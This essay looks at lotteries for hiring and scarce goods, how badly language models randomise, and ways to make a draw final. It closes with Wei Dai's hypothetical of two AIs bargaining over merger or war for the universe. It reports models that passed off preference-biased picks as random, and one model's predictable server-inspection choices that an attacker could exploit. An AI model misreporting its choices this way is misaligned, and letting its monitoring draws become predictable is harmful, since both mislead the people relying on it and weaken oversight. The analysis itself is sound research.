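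A simulation gives some evidence that the rejected applicants could have passed elsewhere. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people who applied more widely, to positions that attracted similar applicants, would still have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

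Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that what matters is who gets a job, and that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one. An interview that doesn't lead to a job may give someone practice or confidence, but often little else. Using a variety of models also doesn't guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose one employer ranks Ann first, Bob second and Carol third, and another ranks them in the opposite order. Ann and Carol get the two jobs, and Bob gets none. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, the result is the same.

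This is a good argument against relying on a variety of models to spread opportunities, but it is weaker against lotteries. If the two employers drew lots each year, the probability of Bob missing out two years running would be only one in nine. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. Jain and colleagues worry that such changes will favour earlier winners, since a job improves the record on which the next score depends.

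### Unequal claims and the loss of reasons

Job applicants are seldom equally qualified. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates any chance, and they argue that even if it does, a lottery can be further from the fair chances than choosing someone directly. For example, if the fair chances for two candidates are 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a fair coin.

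Jain and colleagues accept that some differences are too large for a lottery. They compare two pairs of patients who need a kidney. In one pair, the chances of survival with the kidney are 51 and 49 per cent, and in the other they are 99 and 1 per cent. A lottery weighted by these chances lowers the expected number of survivors by about 0.01 in both cases. The second lottery still seems much worse, because if the weaker candidate wins, a patient who would almost certainly have lived loses the kidney to one who will almost certainly die anyway. In the first pair, the gap between the chances is probably smaller than the error in the estimates.

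They therefore suggest giving some places directly to the strongest candidates and drawing lots only among people near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, several organisations chose from the same people. With this method, the share of people whom every organisation rejected fell by more than a fifth, while the expected success rate of those selected fell by about 2 per cent. They would not use lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to a verdict on the facts and is not competing with the others.

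People who lose a lottery also get no reason they can act on, whereas someone who loses because of a low score can ask what to improve or point out a mistake in the data. This is a real loss when the score measures something well. Near the cut-off, however, the low score would often be a false explanation, because another version of the model would have chosen differently. People in a lottery can still be told what odds they had and why.

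Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in a single shared algorithm, which is that auditors can trace discrimination directly to its ranking. Records of the odds also let auditors check a lottery for discrimination. They need to check because a lottery weighted by biased scores is biased too. Bommasani and colleagues found that for about 11 per cent of positions, the models passed Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, a difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment rules.

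### Language models as dice

Language models are bad at drawing lots when they have to make up the result themselves. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), three models told to choose between two actions with equal probability picked the same one 66.5, 75.2 and 81 per cent of the time when they answered immediately. Their choices varied even less when the odds were unequal. Gemma 4 chose the likelier action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. The other two models became more predictable when they reasoned before answering. A weighted lottery run this way would give the weaker claimant no chance.

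*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models describe a distribution correctly but cannot sample from it. It also reports a test in which the best language model passed fewer than a third of the US standards agency's checks for randomness, while ordinary Python generators passed more than 87 per cent.

Some of the biases would be easy to exploit. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to simulate a fair coin in several languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but leaned towards "Heads" in French. If Ann had heads, she could improve her chances by asking in French. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that reordering the options can change which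 one a model favours. They also told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, at random and with equal probability. It neglected one server so consistently that an attacker who had watched its choices could succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the draw were even.

Seeing earlier draws helps a model even out its choices, but a system that handles each applicant separately may not have access to those draws. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions. When each number was requested separately, ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions.

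When an AI planner is supposed to be impartial, a bias towards its own preferences is worse than an arbitrary bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and, in separate conversations, to choose at random between two of them for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82. Models usually presented their choices as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting, though this doesn't establish that they gave both options an equal chance.

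Giving GPT-5.5 a clock reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time first and then decided which digits would favour which activity. A coin-tossing tool reduced it to 0.14, probably because there was an obvious rule to use, with heads for the first option and tails for the second. The source of randomness therefore has to be outside the model, and the rule has to be fixed before the model sees the result.

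Gu and colleagues found that larger models can convert a random number between 0 and 1 into a choice with the right odds. Letting a model write its own code for the draw is less reliable. In their tests, the system that ran the code appeared to restart its random number generator from the same point each time, so separate draws gave the same results unless the model set a new starting point. They suggest using a separate sampling tool that keeps its state between requests.

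### Making the draw final

A draw can be unfair even if the random number generator is perfect. An operator who favours Ann could toss a fair coin up to three times, stop when she wins and report only that toss. This gives her a ⅞ chance, and the reported result would look normal. To rule this out, the operator can publish the list of claimants, their odds and the rule for choosing, and then use a number that nobody involved controls, such as the result of a public lottery on a date named in advance. Anyone can then repeat the calculation.

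The same record protects the result afterwards. The operator should store the result where every later session can find it, so that Bob cannot get another toss by opening a new session. The operator also should not let the model that hears his complaint order a new draw just because he asks. The rules can still allow corrections for reasons that would apply no matter who had won, such as a false claim or a missing name.

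An operator can correct a lottery that left someone out without giving the loser a second chance. Suppose Ann wins a fair toss against Bob, and the operator then learns that Carol had an equal claim but was not on the list. The operator can hold a further draw that gives Carol the dose with probability ⅓ and lets Ann keep it with probability ⅔. If Bob had won the toss, he would have faced the same draw, so each of the three has an overall chance of ⅓.

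### Two AIs that consider merging

Lotteries may also help AI systems reach agreements with each other. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) wrote that two AIs that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, as two corporations can. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

Two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described a case in which this fails. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by taking half each.

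Suppose a merged AI could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.9 or the staple goal with probability 0.8, and each AI would have a 0.3 chance of success in a war. A merged AI that adds the two utilities will always make paperclips, because 0.9 is more than 0.8.

| Arrangement | Chance of enough paperclips | Chance of enough staples |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Half the universe each | 0 | 0 |
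| Merged AI that adds up utilities | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between the goals | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The staple AI refuses the merger because it would do better in a war. Changing the weights does not help. If the merged AI gives staples more than 1.125 times the weight of paperclips, it will always make staples, and the paperclip AI will refuse. At exactly 1.125, the merged AI is indifferent between the two goals but has no reason to prefer a coin toss. Both original AIs prefer the toss to a war, and Dai concluded that we should not expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs.

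The two AIs can still build a standard expected utility maximiser if they toss the coin before building it. They hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and then build an AI with the winner's goal. That AI has no reason to toss again, because it has only one goal.

Ann and Bob have equal claims, but this coin toss does not require the AIs to have them. If the staple AI had only a 0.1 chance of success in a war, it would accept any lottery that gave its goal more than a one-in-eight chance of selection, so the odds they agree on may reflect their relative strength. Both must also give up their resources before the toss, because a staple AI that lost but could still fight would go to war for a 0.3 chance of success rather than accept no chance.
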